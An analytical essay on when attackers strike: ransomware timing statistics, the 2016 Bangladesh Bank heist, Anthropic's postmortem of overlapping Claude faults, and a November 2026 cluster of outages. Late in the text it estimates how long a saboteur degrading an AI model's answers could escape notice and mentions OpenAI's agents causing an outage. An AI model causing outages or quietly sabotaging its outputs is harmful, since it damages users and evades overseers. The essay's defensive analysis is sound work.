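Ransomware encrypts an organization's files, and the criminals who install it demand money for the key. A gang usually spends days inside a network before it encrypts anything, so it can often choose the hour. Security companies report that most gangs strike when offices are closed, but offices are closed for most of the week, so attacks timed at random would mostly fall in those hours too.

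### Why the hour matters most for encryption

Intruders first get into a network, often with a stolen password. They spread until they control accounts with broad privileges, then copy valuable files to their own servers, and finally encrypt the victim's files. Having copies lets them threaten to publish the files as well as withhold them. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed or suspected data theft in 77% of the ransomware cases that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, up from 57% a year earlier.

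Intruders gain little from an empty office while they are getting in and spreading. In about 85% of the Mandiant cases, they moved between computers with Remote Desktop, a standard Windows tool that administrators also use. A Remote Desktop session at 11 a.m. looks like ordinary work, but at 3 a.m. it may be the only one on the network. A large file transfer also stands out more at night, but fewer people are there to stop it.

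Employees will notice encryption once they are at work, because they can't open their files and there is a ransom note. The gang mainly needs to encrypt as much as it can before someone disconnects the computers. If gangs time their attacks for when few staff are working, they should therefore prefer nights and weekends more strongly for encryption than for data theft.

### Correcting the 88%

Sophos, a British company that investigates break-ins and sells monitoring, covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025 in its yearly report, *Nowhere, man* (2026). In 88% of the ransomware cases, attackers launched the encryption outside the victim's local business hours. The median time from the start of an attack to its detection was three days. It was two days for clients whose networks Sophos already monitored and five for those that called in its emergency team.

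The announcement on Sophos's own website, Sophos (2026), reports that 79% of data theft happened outside business hours, which matches the 78.85% in the full report. MEA Tech Watch's version of the announcement, *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026), incorrectly gives 65%.

Sophos defines working hours as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday. That is 50 of the week's 168 hours, so random timing would put 70% of attacks outside them, compared with 76% for a 40-hour week. If s is the share of attacks outside working hours, the number of attacks per off-hour, compared with the number per working hour, is

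(s / 118) / ((1 − s) / 50)

| | Share outside working hours | Attacks per off-hour, compared with a working hour |
|---|---|---|
| Random timing | 70% | 1.0 |
| Encryption | 88% | 3.1 |
| Data theft | 79% | 1.6 |
| Data theft, with the wrong figure | 65% | 0.8 |

Encryption is therefore about three times as frequent in an off-hour as in a working hour, and the preference for off-hours is weaker for data theft. This pattern is what one would expect if gangs care about thin staffing. The wrong figure would have suggested that data thieves prefer the working day.

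The 88% comes from far fewer than 661 cases. Sophos attributes 22.58% of its ransomware cases to the Akira gang and 11.06% to Qilin, which matches 49 and 24 cases out of 217. The exact share in the report is 88.10%, and no whole number of cases out of 217 gives that figure, so Sophos probably left out attacks with no known time. The smallest total that gives 88.10% is 42 cases, 37 of them outside working hours. Random timing would produce a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time, but with only 42 cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 8.

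### Other years and other investigators

Gestalt IT's *A Tale of Two Data Visualizations* made the same correction to the security company FireEye's earlier finding that 76% of ransomware deployments between 2017 and 2019 came after hours. According to SecurityWeek, FireEye used the same 50-hour working week, so its figure is only slightly above the 70% that random timing would give. FireEye wrote only that some attackers "possibly intentionally" choose such times.

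Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2024) also report 76% for 2023 in *Ransomware Rebounds*, slightly less than in the previous two years. They thought gangs had become less deliberate about timing. Sophos' figures are higher. *The State of Ransomware*, a presentation by the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, quotes 91% from a 2023 Sophos report, and Sophos (2025) gives 83% for 2024.

| Period | Investigator | Share outside working hours | Attacks per off-hour, compared with a working hour |
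|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | FireEye | 76% | 1.3 |
| Reported in 2023 | Sophos (52 cases) | 91% | 4.3 |
| 2023 | Mandiant | 76% | 1.3 |
| 2024 | Sophos | 83% | 2.1 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | Sophos | 88% | 3.1 |

The last column assumes a 50-hour week throughout. It shows no clear trend, and small changes in the percentage change its values a lot. The gap between the companies may come from differences between their clients. In the latest Sophos report, 84% of the organizations have fewer than 1,000 employees and 56% have 250 or fewer. Few companies of that size can afford a night shift, so gangs may gain more by attacking them at night.

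### Nights rather than weekends

Sophos found that ransomware deployments were spread almost evenly across the week, with a slight rise on Thursdays and Fridays. Weekends therefore had at most about 29% of them, their share of the week. Weekday nights had about 60%, although they make up only 42% of the week. FireEye's older data, reported in Security Affairs' *Most ransomware attacks take place outside the working hours*, show a similar split, with 49% on weekday nights and 27% on weekends.

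The risk of being discovered while waiting may explain this. Suppose the median time to detection is three days and defenders are equally likely to discover a gang at any hour. A gang that is ready at 8 a.m. and waits ten hours for the evening then has a 9% chance of being discovered first. A gang that is ready on Monday morning and waits until Friday evening has a 64% chance. These figures probably overstate the risk, because defenders often notice an attack only when the gang steals or encrypts something. Waiting for the weekend is still much riskier than waiting for the evening, and it gives the gang little extra advantage.

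Many gangs stay in a network long enough to choose a weekend for the attack. In Mandiant's 2023 cases, 46% of ransomware deployments came more than a week after entry, yet deployments were spread more evenly across the days of the week than in earlier years. Some gangs deployed ransomware less than five minutes after entry, probably by attacking many vulnerable systems automatically, so they could hardly have chosen a good hour for each victim. A weekend matters more to a thief who needs offices in several countries to be closed, as in the 2016 Bangladesh Bank theft.

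### The Semperis survey

The Semperis survey, by contrast, seems to show a strong weekend effect. Overall, 52% of victims were hit on a weekend or holiday, with national figures ranging from 41% in Canada to 59% in Singapore. Weekends and holidays make up 31% of days, so the overall figure, taken literally, means about 2.4 times as many attacks per day as on ordinary working days.

Repeat attacks could account for all of this. If attack dates were random and respondents said yes when any attack on their organization fell on a weekend or holiday, those with one attack would say yes 31% of the time, those with two 52%, and those with three 67%. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* that 69% of the victims in Semperis' 2026 survey had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If each of those had two or three attacks and the rest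 had one, between 46% and 56% of all victims would say yes by chance.

Semperis' wording doesn't rule this out. The 2025 report describes the 52% as a share of attacks in one place and as a share of attacked respondents in another. The company's announcement, Semperis (2025), calls it a share of all surveyed organizations.

In an earlier survey, 86% of attacked organizations in the United States, Britain, France and Germany were hit on a weekend or holiday, according to BetaNews' *Attackers target holidays and weekends to catch enterprises off guard*. In the 2025 survey, the figures for the same countries were between 50% and 56%. If 86% of attacks fell on weekends and holidays, there would be about 14 times as many attacks per day then as on working days. A change in the question or the respondents is a more likely explanation for the gap than such a large change in the gangs' habits.

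Respondents may also misremember when an attack happened. Semperis asked in the first half of 2025 about attacks in the previous 12 months. An employee may remember the morning someone found the damage, or the weekend spent repairing it, instead of the hour when encryption began. The question is also ambiguous for long attacks, because an attack that lasts three days and starts at a random time has a 71% chance of overlapping a weekend.

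The survey's finding that 60% of attacks followed a merger, a round of layoffs or a stock market listing has a similar weakness. Listings preceded 42% of these attacks, or about a quarter of all those reported. Few companies list their shares in any given year, so respondents may have counted listings from long ago. If the survey set no time limit, almost every attack on a listed company would count.

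Sophos sells the round-the-clock monitoring that its announcement recommends, and Semperis also has something to sell, so both companies have a reason to publicize the 88% and 52% figures without the base rate. Sophos' investigators at least work from logs, and the company publishes its case data so that others can check it.

### Do gangs choose the night?

The high rate outside working hours doesn't prove that gangs choose those hours, since defenders may stop more attacks during working hours. Sophos classifies some attacks in which gangs stole data but failed to encrypt anything as data theft, so the 88% covers only attacks that reached encryption. If gangs tried at random hours and always succeeded outside working hours, defenders would have to stop 68% of attempts during working hours to produce the ratio of 3.1. Thin staffing would then help attackers who hadn't planned for it.

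This probably isn't the whole explanation. Sophos also plotted the starting times of 321 attacks of several kinds from January 2023 to October 2025, including break-ins that never led to encryption. Of these, 37% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., which is 17% of the day, and the four quietest hours were all between 6 a.m. and noon. So attacks that defenders stopped early also often start at night, though the data would still leave out attacks that they blocked before anyone called Sophos.

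The starting times raise another possibility, since intruders have less reason to care about staffing when they first get in. Perhaps night in the victim's time zone is simply daytime for the gang. Suppose a gang in Moscow works from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. In winter, its day would look like this to victims elsewhere:

| Victim's location | Local time of the gang's working day | Share outside the victim's working hours |
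|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 7 a.m. to 4 p.m. | 11% |
| New York | 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. | 78% |
| Los Angeles | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 100% |

Time zones could explain the entire 88% if most of the victims were American, but they couldn't explain night attacks on German companies, because the gang would have to work until the early hours. Sophos' clients are in 70 countries and territories, so comparing European victims with American ones would be a good test of this explanation.

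The best data on gangs' own schedules come from the websites where they name victims and publish stolen files. *Ransomware Operators Keep Business Hours. The Data Proves It* (Paganini, 2026) describes an analysis of 16,699 posts on these sites by 200 groups over two years. The groups posted 3,080 times on Mondays and 1,189 times on Sundays. Half of the posts appeared between 15:00 and 23:00 UTC, which the analysts interpret as working hours in Eastern Europe or Russia.

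The weekday pattern looks like a working week, but the hours fit less well. In Moscow, 15:00 to 23:00 UTC is 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. In New York it is 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. in winter, which is almost exactly office hours. Gangs may work late, or they may post when American victims and journalists are awake. If they also encrypted files at those hours, they would hit New York companies during the working day, which is the opposite of what Sophos found.

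Ransomware gangs' posts about their victims are a poor guide to when the gangs encrypt files. The posts often appear weeks after an attack, and the person who posts may not be the person who encrypts, because many large gangs rent their software to other criminals who carry out the break-ins. Sadayappan and colleagues also warned in 2026 that gangs usually post only victims who refuse to pay, and that some gangs invent or repeat claims.

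Encryption can also take many hours, so a gang that wants to finish before anyone arrives has a reason to start at night. To get eight undisturbed hours before 8 a.m., it has to start by midnight. Long encryption is therefore one reason to choose a thinly staffed period, not a separate explanation for the timing. If gangs started at random, 70% of attacks would start outside working hours, however long each one took. According to SecurityWeek, some gangs instead tied the launch to users' actions, so the victim's employees determined when it happened.

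Spies have more reason than ransomware groups to work during their victim's office hours. A group that wants to read a ministry's email for years needs its logins to look ordinary, and it never has to reveal itself with a ransom note. Sophos' figures can't show whether spies behave this way, because its investigators couldn't tell who was responsible in 84% of the data theft cases. If many of those thieves were spies working by day, that would help explain why data theft is less concentrated at night than encryption.

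### Night shifts and automated triage

Keeping one desk staffed at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for illness and vacation. Of the organizations in the Semperis survey that reduced security staffing on weekends and holidays, 62% wanted to give employees a better work-life balance, 47% were closed at those times, and 29% didn't expect an attack. A small company can share the cost of a night shift by hiring an outside monitoring service, but the proportion of surveyed organizations that run their own security center rose by 28 percentage points in a year, to 76%.

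Software that sorts alerts can work all night, and Semperis says AI is beginning to take over some of the first-level work. Detection is also getting faster. Sophos' *IR and MDR Cases Highlight Attackers Are Exfiltrating Data* (2025) gives a median of 2.7 hours between data theft and detection in 2024, and a year later Sophos put it at 1.87 hours. Sophos attributes the drop both to quicker defenders and to attackers who move faster and make more noise, so automated triage can't explain all of it.

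The off-hours advantage shows no sign of shrinking yet. If automated triage protected companies as well at night as by day, the share of ransomware outside working hours should fall toward 70%, but in Sophos' data it rose from 83% to 88%. The rise could be chance, because there were so few cases. Sophos also added cases from Secureworks, a firm it bought in 2025, which may have changed the mix of victims. A more informative test would compare how much gangs encrypt by day and by night at companies with and without automated triage.

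Attackers are automating too. Sophos verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its 2025 caseload, but CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, from October 2026, suggests much wider use, though "linked" might mean little more than a well-written phishing email. An attack that runs itself could start at 2 a.m. in every victim's time zone without anyone having to work at night. Automation could also make waiting less worthwhile. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time criminals who specialize in break-ins take to pass their access to a second group has fallen sharply from more than eight hours in 2022. A gang that attacks as soon as it gets access leaves defenders less time to find it but can't choose the hour of the attack.

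Triage removes only part of the delay, because someone still has to act on the alert. Suppose encrypting a whole network takes eight hours at a steady pace, and a night attack starts at midnight:

| | Time until the computers are disconnected | Share of files encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| By day, with staff present | 30 minutes | 6% |
| At night, with nobody on duty until 8 a.m. | 8 hours | 100% |
| At night, software phones an engineer at home | 90 minutes | 19% |
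| At night, software disconnects the computers itself | 5 minutes | 1% |

In this example, software that only sorts alerts and leaves them for the morning saves nothing. Phoning an engineer removes most of the gang's advantage, and automatic disconnection removes all of it. But gangs often tamper with security software before they encrypt, so a monitor that stops reporting at night should also trigger a phone call.

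A false alarm can cause automatic disconnection to take a healthy server offline. In many offices this is less disruptive at night, when few people are using the server, while waiting to disconnect does more damage. Those offices should set a lower threshold for automatic disconnection at night than during the day. The best schedule for the water network had a higher threshold at night, because an attack there did little damage then. A hospital that relies on its servers at 3 a.m. would need either a higher threshold than an office or an engineer on duty.

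## The Bangladesh Bank theft of February 2016

In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, ordered transfers of almost $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. About $81 million reached the Philippines, and most of it is still missing. Unlike a ransomware gang that attacks at night and needs only one office to be empty, thieves who move money between banks in several countries have to stay ahead of staff whose weekends and holidays may differ.

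Staff in both New York and Manila had doubts within about a day, and the weekend and holiday closures mostly delayed action on those doubts. The usual explanation is instead that the closures kept anyone from noticing. PCIJ (2020), a Philippine center for investigative journalism, writes that "no one was looking", because Bangladesh Bank had closed for the weekend and it was Chinese New Year in Manila.

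The most detailed records are two sets of accusations. A 2018 criminal complaint from the U.S. Department of Justice charges a North Korean programmer with taking part in the theft. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019) is from its lawsuit against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received the money. It presents only one side, but its times for the final withdrawals closely match RCBC documents that Fortune (2016) described.

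### Six days in three cities

Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday. Dhaka is 11 hours ahead of New York in winter and two hours behind Manila. Times below are local.

| February 2016 | Dhaka | New York | Manila | Money moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 | Open until evening | Open | Open | $101 million leaves the New York Fed |
| Friday 5 | Weekend | Open | Open | $22.7 million leaves the thieves' first accounts at RCBC |
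| Saturday 6 | Weekend | Weekend | Weekend | None recorded |
| Sunday 7 | Open | Weekend | Weekend | None recorded |
| Monday 8 | Open | Open | Holiday | None recorded |
| Tuesday 9 | Open | Open | Open | $58.2 million leaves the same accounts |

The thieves began sending payment orders at 8:55 p.m. on Thursday in Dhaka, when it was morning in New York. The Fed rejected 35 of the 36 orders because they didn't name an intermediary bank to pass the money on. The thieves added the missing details and sent 34 of them again. Between 12:26 and 1:02 p.m., the Fed paid four of these, sending $81 million to four accounts at one RCBC branch. It also paid the one order that had been complete from the start, for $20 million to Sri Lanka.

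The Fed queried the orders with Bangladesh Bank that day and again on Friday, as Fortune (2016) reported, but the bank had closed for the weekend. According to Inquirer's *New York Fed questioned after hack on Bangladesh account*, Congresswoman Carolyn Maloney later asked why the Fed had requested confirmation of all 35 orders but paid five without waiting for it.

On Friday, the accomplices in Manila moved $22.7 million at 3:13 p.m. to an account that the RCBC branch had opened about 13 minutes earlier. At 5:49 p.m., an RCBC operations manager emailed superiors about huge transfers into accounts that had never been active. The bank put a hold on the accounts about an hour later. Managers consulted the branch head, Maia Deguito, who vouched for the clients, and the bank lifted the hold at about 7:30 p.m. As of 2020, Deguito was the only person convicted over the theft.

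Some employees were at Bangladesh Bank over the weekend. They shut down its payment server on Friday, and it was running again on Saturday. But the thieves had disabled the printer that normally made a paper copy of each order, so the weekend only partly explains the delay in Dhaka. When the rest of the staff returned on Sunday, banks in New York and Manila were closed.

Shortly after 5 p.m. Dhaka time on Monday, Bangladesh Bank asked RCBC to stop three of the four payments or freeze the accounts. It was 7 p.m. on a public holiday in Manila, and RCBC was logged off the payment network.

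RCBC logged back on at 9:11 a.m. on Tuesday and found 790 messages. Its head lawyer told a Philippine Senate inquiry that staff read them in order, except for formal stop requests and messages sent as high priority, according to the Inquirer's *RCBC heaps blame on Bangladesh, bank manager for laundering fiasco*. Bangladesh Bank's messages were neither, although the text of each began with "TOP URGENT" three times. RCBC said it could have acted promptly if Bangladesh Bank had sent the standard cancellation message, according to The Daily Star's *Stop payment orders from BB 'vague'*.

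The first $15.2 million left the accounts at 10:24 a.m. RCBC's settlements department began forwarding the warnings to the branch at 10:59, and another $42.9 million left between 11:19 and 11:37. By the time RCBC froze the accounts at 3:31 p.m., they held $68,335.63.

Deguito testified that the money was already gone when the stop order arrived, according to Inquirer's *$81M withdrawn when stop payment order came, says Deguito* (2016). The bank's records suggest that most of the money was still there when the first email was sent, but they don't show when Deguito read that email.

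### What the closures delayed

RCBC's operations manager raised the alarm about 16 hours after the first payment left New York. The final freeze came 110 hours after that payment. About 90 of those hours passed before Bangladesh Bank asked RCBC to act. RCBC logged on and received the request 14 hours later, then froze the accounts a little over six hours after that.

The weekend in Dhaka helped the thieves most because it closed the one bank that could confirm the orders were false, while banks in New York and Manila kept moving money on Friday.

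The Lunar New Year holiday may not have helped the thieves at all. Bangladesh Bank sent its stop requests after 7 p.m. Manila time, so on an ordinary Monday the accomplices could have spent the whole day emptying the accounts before the requests arrived. Because the branch was closed, $58 million stayed in the accounts until Tuesday, and RCBC had the requests for 73 minutes before any of it moved. The holiday did add to the pile of messages that hid the warning, and on an ordinary Monday someone at RCBC might have returned to Friday's suspicions. But a closure is much less useful to a thief when it stops the accomplices as well as the defenders.

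The holiday also added only one day to the three consecutive days each week when banks are closed in at least one of Dhaka, New York and Manila. Banks in Dhaka close on Fridays and Saturdays, and those in the other two cities close on Saturdays and Sundays.

### What stopped the other $850 million

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Complete orders sent to the New York Fed | About $951 million |
| Blocked by the Fed | About $850 million |
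| Returned by the bank in Sri Lanka | $20 million |
| Paid into accounts in the Philippines | $81 million |
| Recovered from the Philippines | About $15 million |

The Fed blocked 30 orders largely by luck. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and the payments were stopped partly because Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker under US sanctions, according to The Daily Star's *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*, which reprints a Reuters investigation. The check apparently still let through at least one order with that street name, since Bangladesh Bank's request to stop the $25 million payment also gives the recipient a Jupiter Street address.

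*Bangladesh reserve heist* reports that the Fed's head lawyer told Maloney its checks screen for people and firms under sanctions and "are not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorized transfer". The Fed relied on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment orders, to authenticate the orders it received. The forged orders passed authentication because they came from Bangladesh Bank's real system.

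Employees at the receiving bank in Sri Lanka noticed that the order misspelled "Foundation" as "Fundation" and that the sum was unusually large, so they returned the money. Neither this check nor the Fed's sanctions screening required anyone to be at work in Dhaka, so sending the orders on a Thursday night did not help the thieves avoid either one.

A bank can recover stolen money if the receiving banks cooperate quickly. In 2016, the same group allegedly stole about $100 million from an African bank and sent it to several Asian countries. The banks there returned it when the African bank asked, according to the Justice Department's complaint.

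### Did the thieves plan the dates?

Some of the planning is documented. The thieves logged in after closing time and set a program that was hiding their traces to erase itself at 6 a.m. on Saturday, a day before most staff in Dhaka would return. Employees had shut down the server on Friday, so the program didn't erase itself and was preserved as evidence. The Justice Department also says that, days before a theft in 2016, someone using an account linked to the group looked up the time zone of an intermediary bank. The department doesn't name the victim, so the search may have been for a different theft.

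Bangladesh Bank alleges that the branch's security cameras were not working from 4 to 9 February and that an investigation found signs of tampering. If so, someone in Manila probably knew when the money was due, but that wouldn't show that the thieves chose the date because of the holiday.

The main evidence that the thieves chose Lunar New Year deliberately is the date itself. A thief who picked a working day in Dhaka at random would pick a Thursday one time in five. If about six weekends a year in the Philippines run into a Monday holiday, a random week would have a long weekend about one time in nine. The chance of both is about 2%, but people picked out this pattern only after the theft, and they might have found another coincidence just as striking.

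A simpler possible explanation is that the thieves struck before the next weekend in Dhaka without checking the Philippine calendar. They reached Bangladesh Bank's payment system on Friday 29 January, so 4 February was their first Thursday evening with access to it. If the group's other thefts also tended to fall before holidays in the countries where the money was going, that could help show that it planned around the Philippine holiday.

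### What a year inside the network cost

The group was researching banks in Bangladesh by October 2014 and had access to Bangladesh Bank's network by March 2015, about 11 months before the theft. The accounts in Manila were opened in May 2015 with $500 each and stayed unused for almost nine months.

The plan could have failed at any time during those months. RCBC sent a thank-you letter to each new account holder, and by August the post had returned four of the five letters as undeliverable. RCBC's rules required the branch to follow up, but it didn't. The Justice Department says defenders at some other banks discovered the group before it could steal anything. If the chance of discovery were 5% each month, an intruder would have a 57% chance of going undetected for 11 months.

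Bangladesh Bank says the thieves used this time to learn how its systems worked, so they probably didn't spend most of it waiting for a holiday. Once they reached the payment system, they waited only six days. Unless they had put off reaching it to fit the calendar, their choice of date delayed the theft by no more than that.

### Holding the money until everyone is back

The New York Fed and Bangladesh Bank tightened security for transfers right after the theft, according to American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says*. The Fed also set up a 24-hour hotline for central banks with accounts there, and SWIFT introduced mandatory security standards for its members. The Philippines extended its money-laundering law to casinos, where much of the stolen money had gone, and its central bank fined RCBC one billion pesos (about $20 million). In Bangladesh, the report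 of the criminal investigation had been postponed for the hundredth time by November 2026, according to bdnews24.com (2026).

A hotline helps only if someone has already noticed the theft. An automatic hold on unusual payments would have kept the money within reach until the staff who could identify the fraud were back at work. Its length matters a great deal. If everything else had happened as it did, a hold that began with the first payment would have released the money at these times:

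| Length of hold | Money held at the New York Fed could leave | Money held at RCBC could leave |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Friday afternoon | Tuesday morning |
| 72 hours | Monday morning | Tuesday morning |
| 96 hours | Monday afternoon | Tuesday morning |
| 120 hours | Tuesday afternoon | Wednesday morning |

Bangladesh Bank contacted RCBC before the working day began in New York on Monday, so a 96-hour hold at the Fed would have given the two institutions a few hours to cancel the payments. At RCBC, even a 24-hour hold would have kept Friday's $22.7 million in place over the long weekend. But RCBC didn't freeze the accounts until Tuesday afternoon, so only the 120-hour hold would have saved nearly all the money there.

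Banks could release a payment only after one full day on which the sender, the paying bank and the recipient's bank were all open, so they wouldn't have to guess the right number of hours to wait. Money sent on an ordinary Monday would arrive on Wednesday. Money sent on the Thursday of the theft would have been held until the following Wednesday. Whichever day a thief chose, the defenders would have a full day together to respond.

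This would be too slow for most payments, but a bank could apply it only to large first payments to new or inactive accounts. All four accounts at RCBC had been inactive since they were opened, so the rule would have caught every payment to them without delaying much ordinary business.

The hold also has to be hard to lift. RCBC's hold on Friday covered the four accounts and the new one that had received the $22.7 million. It would have kept about $66 million at the bank if it had stayed in place. RCBC lifted it on the branch manager's word, although only Bangladesh Bank could confirm that the payments were genuine. If a hold ends only when the sender confirms the payment, the money stays at the bank even if a query goes unanswered over a weekend.

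## Software changes and outages that hide other faults

Users often notice a software fault early, but engineers can take weeks to find the cause, especially if several changes have just been released. In the Bangladesh Bank case, too, bank staff in New York and Manila doubted the payments within about a day, and the long delay came afterward.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August 2025 in the systems that run Claude, the company's AI model. No adversary was involved, but the case suggests how much delay an adversary could have exploited.

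On August 5, Anthropic's servers began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines meant for much longer documents. On August 25, engineers deployed a faulty setting that sometimes made Claude choose words that made no sense in context. On the same day or the next (the postmortem gives both dates), they deployed new code for choosing words. This code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and the bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from the options.

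| | Wrong machines | Nonsense words | Missing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | August 5 | August 25 | August 25 or 26 |
| Requests affected | 0.8% of Sonnet 4's, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| Symptom | Worse answers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Worse answers, on and off |
| Understood by | September 4 | September 2 | September 4 for the Haiku 3.5 model, September 12 for Opus 3 |
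| Fixed | From September 4 | September 2 | September 4 and 12 |
| Delay | 30 days | 8 days | About 10 and 18 days |

Anthropic doesn't say exactly when it understood each fault, so the "understood by" row gives the date when engineers knew enough to act. The first repair took until September 16 to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's, and longer to reach Amazon's. An earlier company notice, which Willison (2025) quotes, dates the third fault to August 26 to September 5, so some dates are uncertain by a day.

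Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. There was only one fault for the first 20 days, so overlapping faults can't explain why nobody found it then. A more likely reason is that it affected so few requests.

Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad, but 50% of answers from the wrong machines are. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong machines, the share of bad answers rises from 5% to 5.36%. A test of 1,000 questions would produce about four more bad answers, while chance typically changes the count by about ten between runs. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, engineers would have to grade about 60,000 answers from before the fault began and 60,000 from after. If 16% of requests were affected, they would need about 230 answers from each period.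 If they compared the two kinds of machine directly, they would need about 20 answers from each.

Anthropic's tests could also miss faults because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the final answer right. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults appeared.

From August 25, overlapping faults made the problem harder to explain. Different models had different symptoms, and a user whose request had gone to the wrong machine was likely to be sent back there, so some people got one bad answer after another while others got none. On August 29, a routine change to how the servers share work sent many more requests to the wrong machines. Complaints jumped that day, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with such an ordinary change. The change also made the first fault easier to notice, because it became about 20 times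 as common at its peak, and the first repairs came within a week.

An earlier workaround had been hiding the compiler bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 after finding that the most likely word sometimes went missing, and removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

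A saboteur who made a small share of answers slightly worse might similarly have gone undiagnosed for about a month, and one who caused obvious errors for about a week. Most of that month had little to do with timing, because the first fault began almost three weeks before the others and was hidden more by its rarity than by the busy period. These delays also depend on users complaining. Quiet data copying gives them nothing to complain about, so we can't estimate from the Claude faults how long it would take to discover.

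### The outages of November 2026

| Organization | Date | What was changing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software | November 12–13 | Planned maintenance, with traffic moved between servers |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | November 13 | A new router, and a switch from copper wire to fiber |
| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | Unspecified technical issue |
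| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 17 to about 20 | Patches for PHP, a programming language |
| Apple | November 17 | An internal update |

Microsoft's outage lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft (2026) traces it to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that connect users to their mailboxes. Maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the remaining servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, and it would have done no harm without the defect.

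Microsoft first blamed the outage on network changes, according to CyberSec24's *Fake Microsoft 365 Outage Notices Target User Logins* (2026). But the defect dated from a July update, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). An engineer who checked only the changes made that week would have found the trigger but not the defect. If an intruder had planted something in July and used it in November, the same check would have found its use but not how it got there.

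At the FAA, network trouble spread to 17 of 22 regional control centers at about 3:30 p.m., and flights didn't resume until 8:15 p.m. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, describes roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The contractor, L3Harris, took several hours to find the source, according to CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026). The network recovered once L3Harris blocked two sites, including one in Arkansas where it was installing a router.

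Blocking the two sites took hours, but L3Harris took 17 days to name a cause, an incompatibility between two types of router that the switch to fiber had made worse. The manufacturer had earlier said that its router worked as the installer had configured it. A person familiar with the inquiry said there was still no final determination, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

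The NSA outage hit a classified internal network during what the agency called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patching PHP, and a source in Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) agreed. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be fixed by November 20.

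Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes". Senator Chuck Schumer called so many outages in a few days "too coincidental" and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge Clayton's explanation. Checking for an attack was reasonable because OpenAI's agents had caused an outage as recently as July.

The cluster itself is weak evidence of one, though. If notable outages happened independently at an average rate of one a week, a given week would have a 0.4% chance of five or more, but a year would have about a 17% chance of at least one such week. At an average of 1.5 outages a week, the chance over a year would be about 62%. Reporters also look harder for outages after the first few and cover some they would otherwise have ignored.

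The outages weren't fully independent either. Senator Mark Warner pointed out that AI now finds vulnerabilities so quickly that many organizations have to patch at once (Toropin and Tucker, 2026, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*). That rush could cause a cluster of outages without anyone coordinating them.

### Did intruders use the outages?

There were many break-ins. Ma (2026), in *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*, lists breaches that the travel company Expedia and the football federation FIFA confirmed in November, and several reported only by unnamed sources, including breaches at the FBI, the CIA and two other intelligence agencies. The biggest may be at Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, where intruders used a software vulnerability to reach the system that controls the rest of the platform.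 Three people described the breach to Reuters, and the Air Force declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026).

Nothing in these accounts shows that the intruders timed their work to the outages. The accounts mostly give the date when someone discovered or disclosed a breach, which may be months after it began. Staff found the Cloud One breach "within the past month or so" before November 27, and nobody has said publicly when the intruders got in. Attackers in the same wave had also hit hundreds of organizations in October, before any of the five outages.

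Even if break-ins did rise during the outages, the vulnerabilities might be the reason. Security teams were already rushing to fix PHP in October. Intruders can exploit a newly discovered flaw, so defenders have to patch it, and hurried patching causes outages. Break-ins and outages would therefore tend to rise together even if intruders ignored the outages.

Starting dates would allow a proper test. The six days from November 12 to 17 are a fifth of the month, so if investigators could date 30 separate break-ins that began in November, about six should have begun in those days by chance. Eleven or more would begin then by chance less than 3% of the time. Investigators would have to count one gang's simultaneous attacks on many victims as a single case.

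An outsider could hardly have planned for these outages, because almost nobody knew they were coming. At most, someone already inside a network could have reacted during the five hours of the FAA outage or the 24 hours of Microsoft's. Microsoft's outage would have been more useful to an intruder, because the company's list of affected services includes Defender, which watches for attacks, and Purview, which helps protect sensitive data. Customers who received security alerts by email might also have seen them late.

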